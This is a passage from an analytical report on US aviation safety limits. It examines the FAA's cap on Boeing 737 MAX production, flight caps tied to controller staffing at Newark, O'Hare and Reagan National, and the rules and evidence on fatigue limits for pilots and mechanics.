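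Several workers told the NTSB that they felt pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it undue. The NTSB wanted to survey many more workers, but a strike in 2024 prevented this. The agency reached no conclusion about whether pressure on the line was harmful.

### A freeze at the existing rate

On 24 January 2024 the FAA (2024) announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand MAX production, or approve new production lines, until the company had resolved its quality problems. The announcement did not include the limit of 38 aircraft a month or cite a legal provision. The most likely legal basis is the FAA's control of certificates. Boeing builds aircraft under an FAA production certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. The FAA (2025) reports that it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. The agency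 therefore needed no new power to hold up deliveries. Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024) called the freeze unprecedented and reported that Boeing could continue production at its current rate.

The limit of 38 aircraft a month was therefore roughly the top of Boeing's existing production range. Nobody had shown that 38 was safe by measuring how defects changed with the production rate. Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft at a rate the limit would have allowed, so imposing it a year earlier would probably not have prevented the bolts from being left out.

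The limit counts finished aircraft, which is easy to check but only loosely related to the strain on mechanics and inspectors. Building 35 aircraft in a month with many faulty fuselages can be harder on them than building 38 with good ones. The limit also lets a factory shift the strain by moving aircraft out on schedule with work unfinished and completing it outside. Only the FAA can relax the limit, and it tied any increase to quality measures that cover some of the problems that the aircraft count misses.

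### Six measures of quality

In February 2024 the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to fix its quality problems. Boeing chose six indicators from the many it already tracked and worked with the FAA to make them reflect risk rather than output. The definitions below combine the NTSB's account with Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*.

| Indicator | What Boeing measures |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of current staff whom Boeing considers proficient in core skills |
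| Notice of escape rework hours | Time spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants |
| Supplier shortages | Shortages per day from suppliers and Boeing's parts plants |
| Rework hours per aircraft | Time spent correcting work in final assembly, for each aircraft |
| Travellers at factory rollout | Unfinished jobs on aircraft that leave final assembly |
| Ticketing performance | Defects that got past Boeing's quality checks, per aircraft that has reached certification ("ticketing") but not delivery |

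Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the indicators had control limits and that crossing one would trigger corrective action. The NTSB's account doesn't include values for these limits, so readers cannot tell how close Boeing was to them when the FAA allowed more production. Rework hours per aircraft can be compared fairly between production rates of 38 and 47 aircraft a month, but shortages per day would tend to rise with output even if suppliers were equally reliable.

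None of the six indicators would have directly revealed the missing bolts. The bad rivets would have counted as a supplier's faulty work, but no record showed that anyone had taken the bolts out, and the paperwork listed the job as complete. The indicators can show conditions that make such a mistake more likely, such as untrained staff and jobs done out of order. They also depend on people reporting defects. Rework hours can fall because work has improved or because mechanics have stopped recording problems, and some Renton workers told the NTSB that they feared reprisals for speaking up. The FAA's own inspectors on the factory floor are the main protection against such underreporting.

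Boeing also introduced a "move ready" rule, which more directly addresses what went wrong in September 2023. An aircraft may not move to the next position in the factory until workers have completed certain milestones. This tempo limit tightens automatically when quality is poor, and it might have held the Alaska Airlines aircraft in place until someone replaced the rivets. The rule's weakness is that Boeing can move an unfinished aircraft if it carries out a risk assessment and has a mitigation plan. The Navy's mitigation plans before 2017 show how such exceptions can become routine.

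### Raising the limit in steps

Before each increase, Boeing has to hold its current rate with good indicators. FAA inspectors then review the production lines, and the process ends with what Boeing calls a capstone review. Aviation analysts at AirInsight reported in autumn 2025 that Boeing had met its quality requirements at 38 aircraft a month for several months. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, plans to raise the monthly rate by five aircraft at a time, about six months apart, according to a Seattle Times report carried by AviationPros.

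In July 2025 Bryan Bedford, Whitaker's successor, said that Boeing had not yet asked for an increase and that a comprehensive review would have to come first (Forecast International, *‘A Long Ways Away’*). The FAA approved 42 a month on 17 October. In May 2026 Boeing passed the review for 47, after testing its production system at that pace. Ortberg called the indicators "very positive" and predicted that the company would reach 47 within a couple of months (Boeing, *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says*, 2026).

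Reports disagree about whether the FAA raised the limit or removed it. The Seattle Times wrote that the agency lifted the cap in October 2025, while AirInsight's *737 MAX* dates its removal to March 2026. The FAA's own statements suggest that it raised the limit. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that in October 2025 the agency said it was allowing 42 aircraft a month instead of 38. The following May, two months after the supposed removal, The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* still described output as capped at 42. An FAA spokesperson then said that inspectors had reviewed the lines to ensure that the new increase would be safe. Neither statement announced an end to the limit, though the FAA's wording changed from allowing an increase in 2025 to supporting one in 2026.

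Boeing has found a rate of 47 aircraft a month harder to sustain than it expected. Ortberg said in September 2026 that the Renton factory could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing delivered 41 MAXs in August 2026, although deliveries are an imperfect guide to production and August is usually slow. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported that by late October Boeing expected to stabilise at 47 only in 2027 and to reach 52 in the second half of that year.

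The step to 52 aircraft a month depends on a new assembly line in Everett, about 40 miles from Renton. Johnsson and Ostrower reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (November 2026) that the 737 was now on the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still has to complete an FAA audit before it can speed up the line and deliver aircraft from it. In January 2024 the FAA froze both production increases and new lines, and it is now relaxing both limits.

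### What the limit changed

Output stayed below 38 a month throughout 2024. Whitaker told senators that June, "They are operating below that cap," Skift reported. A strike later that year idled Boeing's factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing said it reached 38 a month in the second quarter of 2025, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The limit could therefore have held production down for at most six and a half of the nearly 21 months before the FAA raised it.

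In September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether a lower cap would work better, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2024) reposted. Whitaker explained the limit's effect in financial terms, saying that Boeing could not become profitable without growing, and could not grow without improving safety. A limit can have this effect even while output is below it, because it changes what a company can plan and promise to investors. The cap also stopped Boeing from making up for the strike by building more than 38 aircraft a month afterwards. This financial explanation of why Boeing's managers took the indicators seriously is plausible but difficult to test.

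The published figures on quality are encouraging but limited. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that travelled work has fallen by 75% since February 2024. Ortberg said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. Neither figure comes with a starting level, so it is unclear how much faulty work remains. The 40% figure may also overstate the improvement, because Boeing was still recovering from the strike at the start of 2025 and rework may have been unusually high. Scott Hamilton, a trade analyst, has noted that Boeing released little data to support its claims of progress.

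Audits do not settle the matter. Before the accident, 76 audits at Renton produced 68 alleged violations, about 0.9 per audit. The FAA's six-week audit afterwards found failures in process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) omitted the details because of a continuing investigation. A later count would need careful interpretation, since more inspectors looking harder will find more violations even in a factory that is improving.

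Accidents are too rare to show whether the factory has improved. When airlines inspected the other grounded 737-9s, they found the bolts in place on every aircraft they checked. A mistake that uncommon could easily not happen again for years, even if the factory changed nothing.

The FAA and Boeing made several other changes around the same time, and most of them address the missing bolts more directly than the production limit does. The FAA put more inspectors in the factory and began hiring at least 15 more to cover Boeing and its suppliers. Boeing added inspections at nine critical points, rewrote the removal instruction and barred untrained staff from starting a removal. New door mechanics must now perform each of their tasks ten times under supervision. Boeing also replaced its senior leaders.

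In May 2024 Boeing's finance chief said that fuselages had needed less rework since the company began refusing defective ones at Spirit's plant in Wichita. The limit clearly did not cause this improvement, because output was then below 38 a month and the limit was not slowing the line. The strike's effect on quality is less clear. It took pressure off production for weeks, but Broderick, in *Work Stoppage Interrupts Boeing's Quality Improvement Push*, treated it as a setback to the quality programme.

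The strongest argument for the limit is that it gave Boeing time to establish these reforms before production grew again. Training a mechanic through ten supervised repetitions takes longer when the line is speeding up and the trainers are busy. If Boeing had returned to 50 aircraft a month in 2025, the same reforms might have achieved less. This is a judgement, because no comparable factory made the reforms without a limit.

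### Steady production and the timing of the increases

Ortberg puts stable production ahead of speed, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing CEO*. The reasoning is that on a steady line, parts arrive when mechanics need them, crews do the same jobs in the same order, and recruits join no faster than others can train them. The history of the Renton factory supports this. Boeing lost experienced workers when output collapsed and hired novices when it recovered, and both changes contributed to the state of the door team in September 2023. But this is an argument for holding a rate, whether 38 or 47, and every increase disturbs the steadiness that Boeing says it wants. The defence of the increases has to be that small steps with long pauses between them cause little disruption.

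There are reasons to think the FAA raised the limit too soon. Its audits had missed the repeated trouble with removals, and it raised the limit twice before the last of its target dates for correcting weaknesses in its oversight, which ran from September 2025 to March 2028. In June 2025 the NTSB had asked it to convene an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, because the question of pressure on the line was still open. Bedford also sounded eager for growth, and a regulator who predicts approvals makes it harder for inspectors to refuse one. Shepardson (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bedford said it was "important for the country that Boeing is successful" and expected further increases within 90 days.

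The slow progress since then can support either side. Boeing could not hold production at 47 a month when it said it would, which suggests that a short test and a review beforehand are poor evidence that a factory can sustain a new rate for months. On the other hand, the known cause was a shortage of wings, not a rise in defects, and Boeing postponed the next increase. Since September 2025 the FAA has also let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors can spend more time on critical stages of assembly. This means fewer independent checks on finished aircraft but more during assembly, when an inspector might have seen an open plug.

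Boeing also faces a limit that the FAA did not set. It once hoped to build 57 MAXs a month at Renton, but Ortberg said in May 2026 that it could not do so "with our current safety and quality processes". This limit has a firmer basis than the FAA's cap of 38 a month had, because it comes from the time the work takes when people do it properly. Boeing is therefore adding the line in Everett, which will need its own trained mechanics and experienced inspectors.

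## Flight limits tied to air traffic controller staffing

At some crowded airports the FAA limits how many flights airlines may schedule, partly because it employs too few air traffic controllers. Since 2025 it has capped flights at Newark and Chicago O'Hare, cut them at 40 large airports during a government shutdown, and lowered the arrival rate at Washington's Reagan National Airport after a collision that killed 67 people. The caps have probably prevented some delays, but there is very little evidence on whether they have made flying safer.

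### How a controller's workload builds up

A controller works at a "position", which covers a block of airspace, a runway or a set of taxiways, and keeps the aircraft there a safe distance apart. The work grows faster than the number of aircraft, because any two of them could come into conflict. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n aircraft, so six aircraft make 15 pairs and twelve make 66. Fixed routes and assigned heights keep the aircraft in most pairs well apart. In complex airspace, where routes cross and helicopters mix with jets, the controller has to watch more of the pairs.

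When traffic builds up, a manager who has enough staff can open another position or give the controller an assistant. Otherwise, the manager leaves positions combined, and one controller does the work of two. If two positions have six aircraft each, combining them raises the number of pairs of aircraft one controller has to watch from 15 to 66.

The FAA sets a staffing target for each of its 313 facilities. According to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a National Academies study by outside experts, the FAA's finance office works out which positions should be open on a day busier than 90% of days, and how many controllers are needed to cover them. The calculation follows FAA guidance that controllers should average no more than five hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic. In fiscal 2024, 31% of facilities were more than 10% below target. The target counts people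 on the payroll, so a facility can meet it and still be short of controllers on a particular night.

### What the National Academies could not show

Between fiscal 2010 and 2024 the controller workforce shrank by 13% while traffic grew by 4%. Overtime rose from 2% of hours worked to 9%, and FAA officials told the committee that anything above 2% could be a sign of too few staff. The committee expected to find most of the overtime at understaffed facilities, which would have helped confirm that the staffing targets were about right.

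The link between understaffing and overtime turned out to be weak. Facilities more than 15% below their staffing target had the most overtime, at 9 to 12%, but those more than 15% above target still had 6 or 7%. The control tower in Columbus, Ohio, had enough staff by the FAA's standard. From 2019 to 2024 its traffic fell 8% and its staff grew 3%, yet its overtime rose 23%. On Mondays it scheduled 27 controllers when the FAA's software recommended 18, and some controllers complained of compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the extra day. The committee found 71 facilities, including Columbus, where traffic fell, staffing improved and overtime rose. It suspected inefficient scheduling but did not have the shift records to check.

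The order of shifts also causes fatigue. For decades many controllers worked a pattern called the "rattler": two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and then a night shift that began eight hours after the last morning shift ended. Some slept as little as three hours before the night shift. In January 2025 the FAA began to require 10 hours off between shifts, and 12 before and after a night shift. Managers had often broken the earlier limits. The FAA found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules in the schedules published for 2024, and the scheduling program most facilities use does not check for most of them.

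The committee could not establish how understaffing affects safety. The FAA had not released its confidential reports on close calls for independent research, and the committee could not separate the effect of short staffing from that of tiring shift patterns. The public figures do not show a decline in safety. En route centres, which control aircraft at cruising height, recorded 8.59 losses of the required separation per million flights in fiscal 2023, down from an average of 10.33 in 2017 to 2019. These national averages could hide problems at a few facilities. At nine facilities, including two that handle New York's traffic, more than a fifth of the two-week time sheets showed at least 96 hours of work, equivalent to six eight-hour days a week.

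### Newark's 72 flights an hour

In July 2024 the FAA moved control of Newark's airspace from its short-staffed New York approach facility to Philadelphia. An approach facility is a radar room that guides aircraft as they climb away from airports and descend towards them. The following spring Newark had equipment failures, too few controllers and a runway closed for construction, all at the same time. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025) cut the airport's limit from 77 flights an hour to 56 during construction and 68 afterwards.

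The FAA raised the limit to 72 (36 arrivals and 36 departures) starting in October 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* that the FAA would keep this limit until 30 October 2027. The table compares the limit with the number of certified controllers, who are qualified to work alone.

| | June 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights allowed per hour | 68 | 72 (from October) | 72 |
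| Certified controllers in the Newark unit | 24 | 22 | 28 |
| Target for the Newark unit | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Certified controllers at the whole Philadelphia facility | 82 | 82 | 74 |

The limit does not follow staffing closely. The FAA raised it by four flights an hour after the unit had lost two controllers, and has not raised it since the unit gained six. Simple proportion would be too crude a rule, because overtime fills some of the gap and a position needs a controller even when traffic is light. It would allow 28 controllers only 47 flights an hour, if 46 controllers are the right number for 77. But the FAA did not explain in its orders how it used the number of controllers to set the number of flights.

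The Newark unit's gain also looks less impressive because the number of certified controllers in the rest of the Philadelphia facility fell from 60 to 46 over the same nine months. Some of the 28 in the Newark unit may have left since June, because 14 were due to return to New York by the end of July 2026 under an earlier agreement.

An airline that exceeds the limit risks a fine of up to $75,000 per flight, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025). However, the FAA did not require cuts from foreign airlines or from airlines with fewer than ten daily round trips, and it accepts charter and other unscheduled flights when there is room. It also encouraged operators it could not accommodate to use nearby airports. That can move work to the New York approach facility, which had 57% of its target number of controllers in June 2026.

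The FAA can change the limit whenever it chooses. Its stated test for allowing more flights is whether they would significantly increase delays, and it has set no separate test for controllers' workload or close calls.

### Bargaining over O'Hare

Airlines planned about 3,080 flights on peak days at O'Hare in the summer of 2026, around 15% more than a year earlier. This was partly because Chicago allocates gates according to how much each airline flies. United and American were competing for gates, so each had an incentive to schedule more flights even if the airport might not be able to handle them.

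American law lets the FAA call airlines together to negotiate flight cuts. For Chicago O'Hare, the FAA first proposed a limit of 2,800 flights a day, which it described as "manageable" with existing staff and infrastructure, according to CBS News' *FAA planning to reduce flights at O'Hare International Airport*. Two weeks after the first meeting was due to open, it lowered the proposal to 2,608 because it had become worried about taxiway construction. The city's aviation department wanted 2,800 and argued that the work would be less disruptive than in 2025. The FAA partly accepted this argument and settled on 2,708. CBS News' *FAA orders Chicago O'Hare International Airport to cut over 300 planned flights* (2026) called the number a compromise and reported that some proposals had been as low as 2,400.

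The FAA said it aimed to keep delays no worse than in the summer of 2025. Its Federal Register order, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026), gives that summer's peak as 2,608 flights in one place and about 2,680 in another. The difference of about 72 flights is most of the 100 that the FAA added to its previous offer. The FAA named the taxiways as the main constraint, so controller staffing only partly explains O'Hare's limit. The FAA set lower limits for some half-hours, partly to meet controllers' staffing needs, with limits ranging from 30 flights to 84.

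The FAA also had to decide which airlines would lose flights. United wanted it to base the cuts on the 2026 schedules or adjust for recent changes in gates. The FAA used the 2025 schedules, because cuts based on planned flights would reward airlines for padding their schedules.

The cap took effect on 2 June, and in July the FAA extended it to the end of October 2027. It prevented a surge but did not reduce traffic. O'Hare had 245,719 take-offs and landings from June to August, about 6% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record* (2026).

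### The cuts during the 2025 shutdown

Controllers had to work without pay during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, and a growing number stayed away from work. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to cut 4% of their domestic flights at 40 large airports, and it planned to increase the cut to 10% within a week. The FAA stopped increasing the cut at 6% when the shutdown ended on 12 November, and lifted the order on 17 November.

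Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that more aircraft were coming too close together, runway intrusions had increased, and pilots were reporting slower responses from controllers. The government did not publish the data behind these statements when it ordered the 10% flight cuts, so outsiders could not judge whether 10% was the right figure or whether the reported changes were more than chance.

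The FAA did publish the number of "staffing triggers", which are occasions when a facility has too few controllers for the expected traffic and has to slow or reroute flights. The number fell from a record 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November. The flight cuts may have helped, but the fall also followed the end of the shutdown, when controllers could expect their pay again. Still, this limit was better designed than the one at Newark in that the FAA tied it to a staffing measure that changed daily and ended it when that measure recovered.

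### The collisions at Washington and LaGuardia

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National. One controller was handling two positions, one for helicopters and one for aircraft using the runways. The NTSB, which completed its investigation a year later, mainly blamed the FAA for a helicopter route that ran too close to a landing path and for relying on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

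The NTSB also found that combined positions had overloaded the controller, which contributed to the crash, and that the warnings to both crews were inadequate. It named the airport's arrival rate as another contributing factor, calling the rate unsustainable and finding that airline schedules had regularly strained the tower's staff. The Army's investigation put more weight on the controller and concluded that the controller could have prevented the crash. However, the general who led it considered two broken radio transmissions the most important contributing factor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026).

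Reagan National already had a limit of 36 arrivals an hour before the collision, but it was too high to provide protection. The FAA cut it to 26 after the collision and raised it to 30 in January 2026, after a safety assessment and the addition of tower staff. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a second National Academies committee recommended spreading flights more evenly within each hour. An airport can keep to 30 arrivals an hour and still receive 20 of them in one half-hour, a rate of 40 an hour.

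The collision at LaGuardia on 22 March 2026 shows a staffing problem that a cap on flights does not address. Shortly after 11:30 pm, a controller cleared an Air Canada Express jet to land and, less than two minutes later, cleared a fire truck to cross the same runway. Both of the jet's pilots died in the collision. The truck was out while the airport dealt with a burning smell in another aircraft's cockpit. Funk reported in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* that two controllers were on duty and two others had left about an hour before their shift ended.

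The NTSB has so far issued only a preliminary report. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Los controladores de tráfico aéreo supuestamente abandonaron el trabajo temprano*, the report found that the driver did not realise the controller's calls to stop were meant for the truck, which had no transponder to report its position. The FAA has moved to dismiss the two controllers who left early. Up in the Sky's *Na dodelijke crash* (2026) noted that controllers at American airports commonly leave early if a supervisor agrees, and that it is unclear how far thin staffing contributed to the crash.

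If staffing did contribute, requiring a minimum number of controllers in the tower would address the problem more directly than reducing flights. Newark's hourly flight limit, for comparison, stops applying at 11 pm.

### Have the limits worked?

The case that flight limits improve punctuality is reasonable but incomplete. According to the queue formula, a small cut in traffic near full capacity can greatly shorten delays. Duffy credits the Newark limit and repairs to the airport's communications with making it the most punctual airport in the New York area. A closed runway also reopened that June, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the limit alone. In June 2026, 75% of Newark's arrivals were on time. O'Hare's overall figure in the summer of 2025 was also about 75%, which the FAA considered poor enough to justify a cap.

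Shepardson (2026) reported that runway construction and bad weather caused significant delays at O'Hare in July despite the cap. American argued that the disruption would have been worse without it. That is plausible, since the airlines had planned hundreds more flights a day, but it cannot be tested. The cap also did not prevent a controller shortage from stopping traffic. At the start of the Thanksgiving travel period in November 2026, the FAA held flights bound for O'Hare on the ground for about 90 minutes because Chicago's approach facility was short of staff. The facility had 77 controllers in March against a target of 102, according to AVweb's *Staffing Shortage Prompts Ground Stop at Chicago O’Hare* (2026).

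Ground stops also make it hard to detect a safety benefit from schedule caps. When controllers cannot handle the traffic, the FAA can delay flights before takeoff, whether or not schedules are capped. A cap mostly replaces these unplanned delays with flights that airlines never sell. It should still improve safety somewhat, because controllers spend less time near their limit and managers make fewer decisions under pressure. But the FAA's orders for Newark and O'Hare do not compare close calls per flight before and after a limit, and fatal accidents are too rare to measure the effect.

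The strongest evidence that flight limits improve safety comes from Reagan National, where the NTSB directly linked the arrival rate to strain on tower controllers. But the FAA restricted helicopters there at the same time as it cut arrivals. Keeping helicopters out of the landing path addresses the cause of the 2025 midair collision there more directly, so a better safety record after both changes would not show how much the lower arrival rate had contributed.

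### Rationing flights while controllers train

Critics can fairly object that a cap rations flights without ending the controller shortage. In March 2023, the FAA began letting airlines cut New York flights because of the shortage without losing priority for future schedules. More than three years later, the New York facility was staffed at only 57% of its target, and the FAA did not expect it to reach 70% until after 2027. Moving control of Newark's airspace to Philadelphia did not solve the problem either. FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Limit on Newark Operations* put New York's staffing at about 50% two months later.

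The FAA cannot quickly fix a controller shortage by hiring. A recruit usually needs two to three years to become fully certified, and longer at the hardest facilities. Much of that training involves handling live traffic beside a certified controller, so a facility short of controllers is also short of instructors. In April 2026 the FAA had more than 11,000 certified controllers and over 4,000 trainees. Until the trainees qualify, the alternatives to capping flights are more overtime, more combined positions or more same-day delays.

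This is a good reason to have a cap, but it does not show that the caps will end on time. The Newark unit gained six certified controllers in nine months. At that pace, and if nobody goes back to New York, it would need another 27 months to gain the remaining 18. It would reach that number in September 2028, almost a year after the limit is due to expire.

The largest airlines are also putting little pressure on regulators to end the limits. United and American praised the extension at O'Hare. United has asked for permanent controls at Newark, where it operates 65 to 70% of flights, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group that opposes concentrated corporate power. A cap protects an airline's existing flights from new competitors as well as from delays. The Port Authority, which runs Newark, has more reason to object, because the cap prevents it from fully using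 improvements it has paid for.

In 2025 United suggested that the FAA set criteria for raising Newark's limit from 72 flights an hour to 77 by the following summer, but the FAA's order included none. Published steps for raising the limit, each tied to a number of certified controllers and a low rate of close calls, would show airlines and Congress how many flights the controller shortage was preventing. They would also give the FAA a reason to lower the limit if controllers left.

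## Working-hour limits for pilots and aircraft mechanics

Tired American pilots and aircraft mechanics can both make mistakes that cause crashes, but the FAA limits their hours very differently. A pilot's maximum working day depends on when it starts and how many flights it includes. Mechanics have no legal maximum working day and can work for more than seven weeks without a day off. Fairly good evidence shows that fatigue causes errors in both jobs, so the science does not explain why the limits differ.

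### One duty day under Part 117

The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) introduced the pilot limits as Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, which took effect in January 2014. Until then, a pilot could in effect work up to 16 hours a day, at any time of day or night. Part 117 mainly limits the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot has to report for work that includes a flight until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The table gives the maximum flight duty period in hours for crews without spare pilots, from *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

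| Pilot reports at | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–3:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4:00–4:59 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5:00–5:59 | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 6:00–6:59 | 13 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 12:00–12:59 | 13 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 13:00–16:59 | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 22:00–22:59 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The limits for pilots are lower at night because people are least alert then. They also take some account of workload, falling as the number of flights rises, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding and dangerous parts of the job.

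A pilot who reports at 6:00 for four flights may be on duty for 12 hours under the FAA's table, so the last flight must reach the gate by 18:00. The pilot may spend nine of those hours at the controls. That limit is eight hours for pilots who report between 20:00 and 4:59, according to AeroSafety World (2012). Airlines may extend the duty period by up to two hours for an unforeseen delay, but the FAA restricts how often they may do this and requires them to report it.

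A pilot must have ten hours off between duty periods, with the chance of eight hours' sleep, so a pilot released at 18:00 cannot start again before 4:00. For a 4:00 start with four flights, the maximum duty period falls to ten hours. The FAA now also requires at least ten hours off between controllers' shifts.

The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* allows a pilot at most 60 duty hours in any 168 hours (seven days), which five 12-hour days would use up. It also allows at most 190 duty hours and 100 flight hours in any 28 days, and 1,000 flight hours in any 365 days. These periods move forward continuously, so an airline cannot avoid the limits by packing work on either side of the end of a month. Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours off in every seven days.

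The limits do not cover some causes of fatigue. The duty period starts at the reporting time, so a three-hour journey to the airport does not count. The rest rule, like the Navy's sleep standard, guarantees time for sleep but cannot ensure that people use it. Part 117 makes pilots responsible for using that time to sleep and forbids them to fly if they are not rested.

Airlines evaded the earlier limits by reclassifying flights. A flight without paying passengers or cargo, such as one to move an aircraft for repair, came under different rules with no comparable hours limit. Three crew members died when a DC-8 on such a flight crashed at Kansas City. They had had a shortened rest after a demanding round trip to Europe. In 1995, the NTSB asked the FAA to close this gap. Part 117 now covers these flights if the pilot also flies passengers in the same duty period.

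### The Colgan crash and the cargo exclusion

Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. The crash drew attention to the working conditions of regional airline pilots, according to AIN's *FAA Issues Pilot Duty Rule, Excludes Cargo Carriers* (2011). The FAA brought pilots, airlines and scientists together that June to work on new working-hour limits, and in August 2010 Congress ordered the agency to finish them within a year.

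The NTSB recommended action on pilot fatigue after the Colgan crash but did not name fatigue as a cause. A 2004 crash near Kirksville, Missouri, that killed 13 people gives Part 117 stronger support. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably affected those pilots' performance, and pointed to a short night's rest, an early start, the number of flights and a long day, all of which the rule now regulates.

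The FAA's original proposal also covered cargo airlines, which objected that a cargo crash would mostly destroy property, that their pilots flew fewer hours than passenger pilots, and that they had spent millions of dollars on places for crews to sleep while workers sorted packages. The FAA left them out of the final rule because of the cost. It estimated that compliance would cost cargo airlines $306 million, and that preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million, depending on the size of the crew. The rule would therefore have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 fatal crashes for its benefits to equal its cost.

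The Independent Pilots Association, the union for UPS pilots, sued the FAA. While preparing its defence, the agency found errors in its cost figures and had them redone. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) put the cost at $452 million and the benefit at only $3 million to $10 million. The union's president rejected the whole approach and said Congress had not meant the FAA to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right", as reported in Occupational Health and Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). The union lost in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), where the D.C. Circuit held that the FAA could reasonably consider costs and that its analysis was sound enough.

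The unions had the better argument about fatigue. The NTSB agreed with them that there was no scientific justification for letting some groups of pilots work longer hours. The FAA refused to exempt charter airlines that carry passengers because the type of operation does not make a pilot less tired, and this reasoning applies equally to cargo pilots. The FAA's case for exempting cargo airlines depended on how many people a crash would kill, and on that measure the costs of including them far exceeded the benefits.

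However, the FAA did not strictly apply the same cost-benefit test to the passenger rule. Its main estimate of the benefits was $376 million, slightly below the cost of $390 million, and it relied on benefits it had not quantified to make up the difference. Cargo airlines may adopt Part 117 voluntarily, but not flight by flight. Airlines that do not adopt it can still schedule a two-pilot crew for 16 hours at any time of day.

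### How a mechanic can work 52 days in a row

The one-sentence US rule for airline mechanics requires an airline to give each mechanic at least 24 consecutive hours off in any seven days, "or the equivalent thereof within any one calendar month". *Fatigue Risk in Maintenance*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, quotes the rule in full.

An FAA research report found that this wording allows 52 consecutive working days, according to *Finding a Foothold* (Werfelman, 2011). For example, if two consecutive months each have 30 days and four days off count as the monthly equivalent, a mechanic could take off the first four days of the first month and the last four days of the second, and work the 52 days in between. The total can vary by a day or two with the length of the months.

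In 2011, New Zealand required mechanics to have had eight hours off immediately before work and four 24-hour periods off in the preceding month. Because the month was counted back from each day of work, mechanics could work at most about 26 days in a row, half as many as if the four days off were counted by calendar month. China set the tightest limits, with eight hours a day, 40 hours a week and no more than 36 hours of overtime a month, or a little over 200 hours a month in total. In special circumstances, a mechanic there could work 11 hours in a day. Either country may have changed its rules since.

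One argument for giving mechanics looser hour limits is that they usually set their own pace. A mechanic who feels slow can pause or repeat a step, which a pilot on final approach cannot do. Mechanics also rarely cross time zones. On the other hand, a mechanic's mistake can stay hidden for months, as the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines 737 did, while a pilot's usually shows at once. Mechanics also do much of their work at night, when airlines can spare the aircraft.

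### The evidence on long days and night work

Goode (2003), in *Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?*, examined 55 American airline accidents between 1978 and 1999 that involved human error. He compared the time each captain had been on duty with the normal pattern of captains' duty hours at ten airlines in one month of 1999. If time on duty did not affect accident risk, accidents would be spread in proportion to those hours. The expected numbers below are calculated from his data.

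| Hour of duty | Share of all duty hours | Expected accidents | Actual accidents | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35% | 19.0 | 15 | 0.79 |
| 4–6 | 33% | 17.9 | 15 | 0.84 |
| 7–9 | 23% | 12.6 | 14 | 1.11 |
| 10–12 | 9% | 4.9 | 8 | 1.65 |
| 13 or more | 1% | 0.5 | 3 | 5.62 |

The rate in the last row is high but is based on only three accidents. Goode used a chi-squared test, which squares the gap between actual and expected accidents in each row, divides the square by the expected number, and adds up the results. The total is 14.9, well above the 9.5 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But the last row contributes 11.4 of it, and the test is unreliable when the expected number is as small as half an accident. Combining the last two rows gives a firmer result. Captains had 11 accidents from the tenth hour onwards, about twice the 5.4 expected, and that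 many or more would occur by chance only about one time in 50.

Tiredness may not account for the whole increase, because later hours of duty tend to fall later in the day, when it is more often dark. Goode also assumed that work patterns in one month of 1999 were typical of the previous two decades.

The FAA relied on Goode and on a review of accidents in other kinds of work, which found that the risk in the 12th hour of a shift was more than twice that in the 8th. Studies of truck drivers showed a slower rise. None of this evidence points to a particular limit, and Goode found that risk rose fairly steadily, with no sudden jump. After airlines commented on the proposal, the FAA raised most of the daily duty limits to make scheduling easier. The exact numbers in the table are therefore partly a compromise, although the evidence supports their general pattern.

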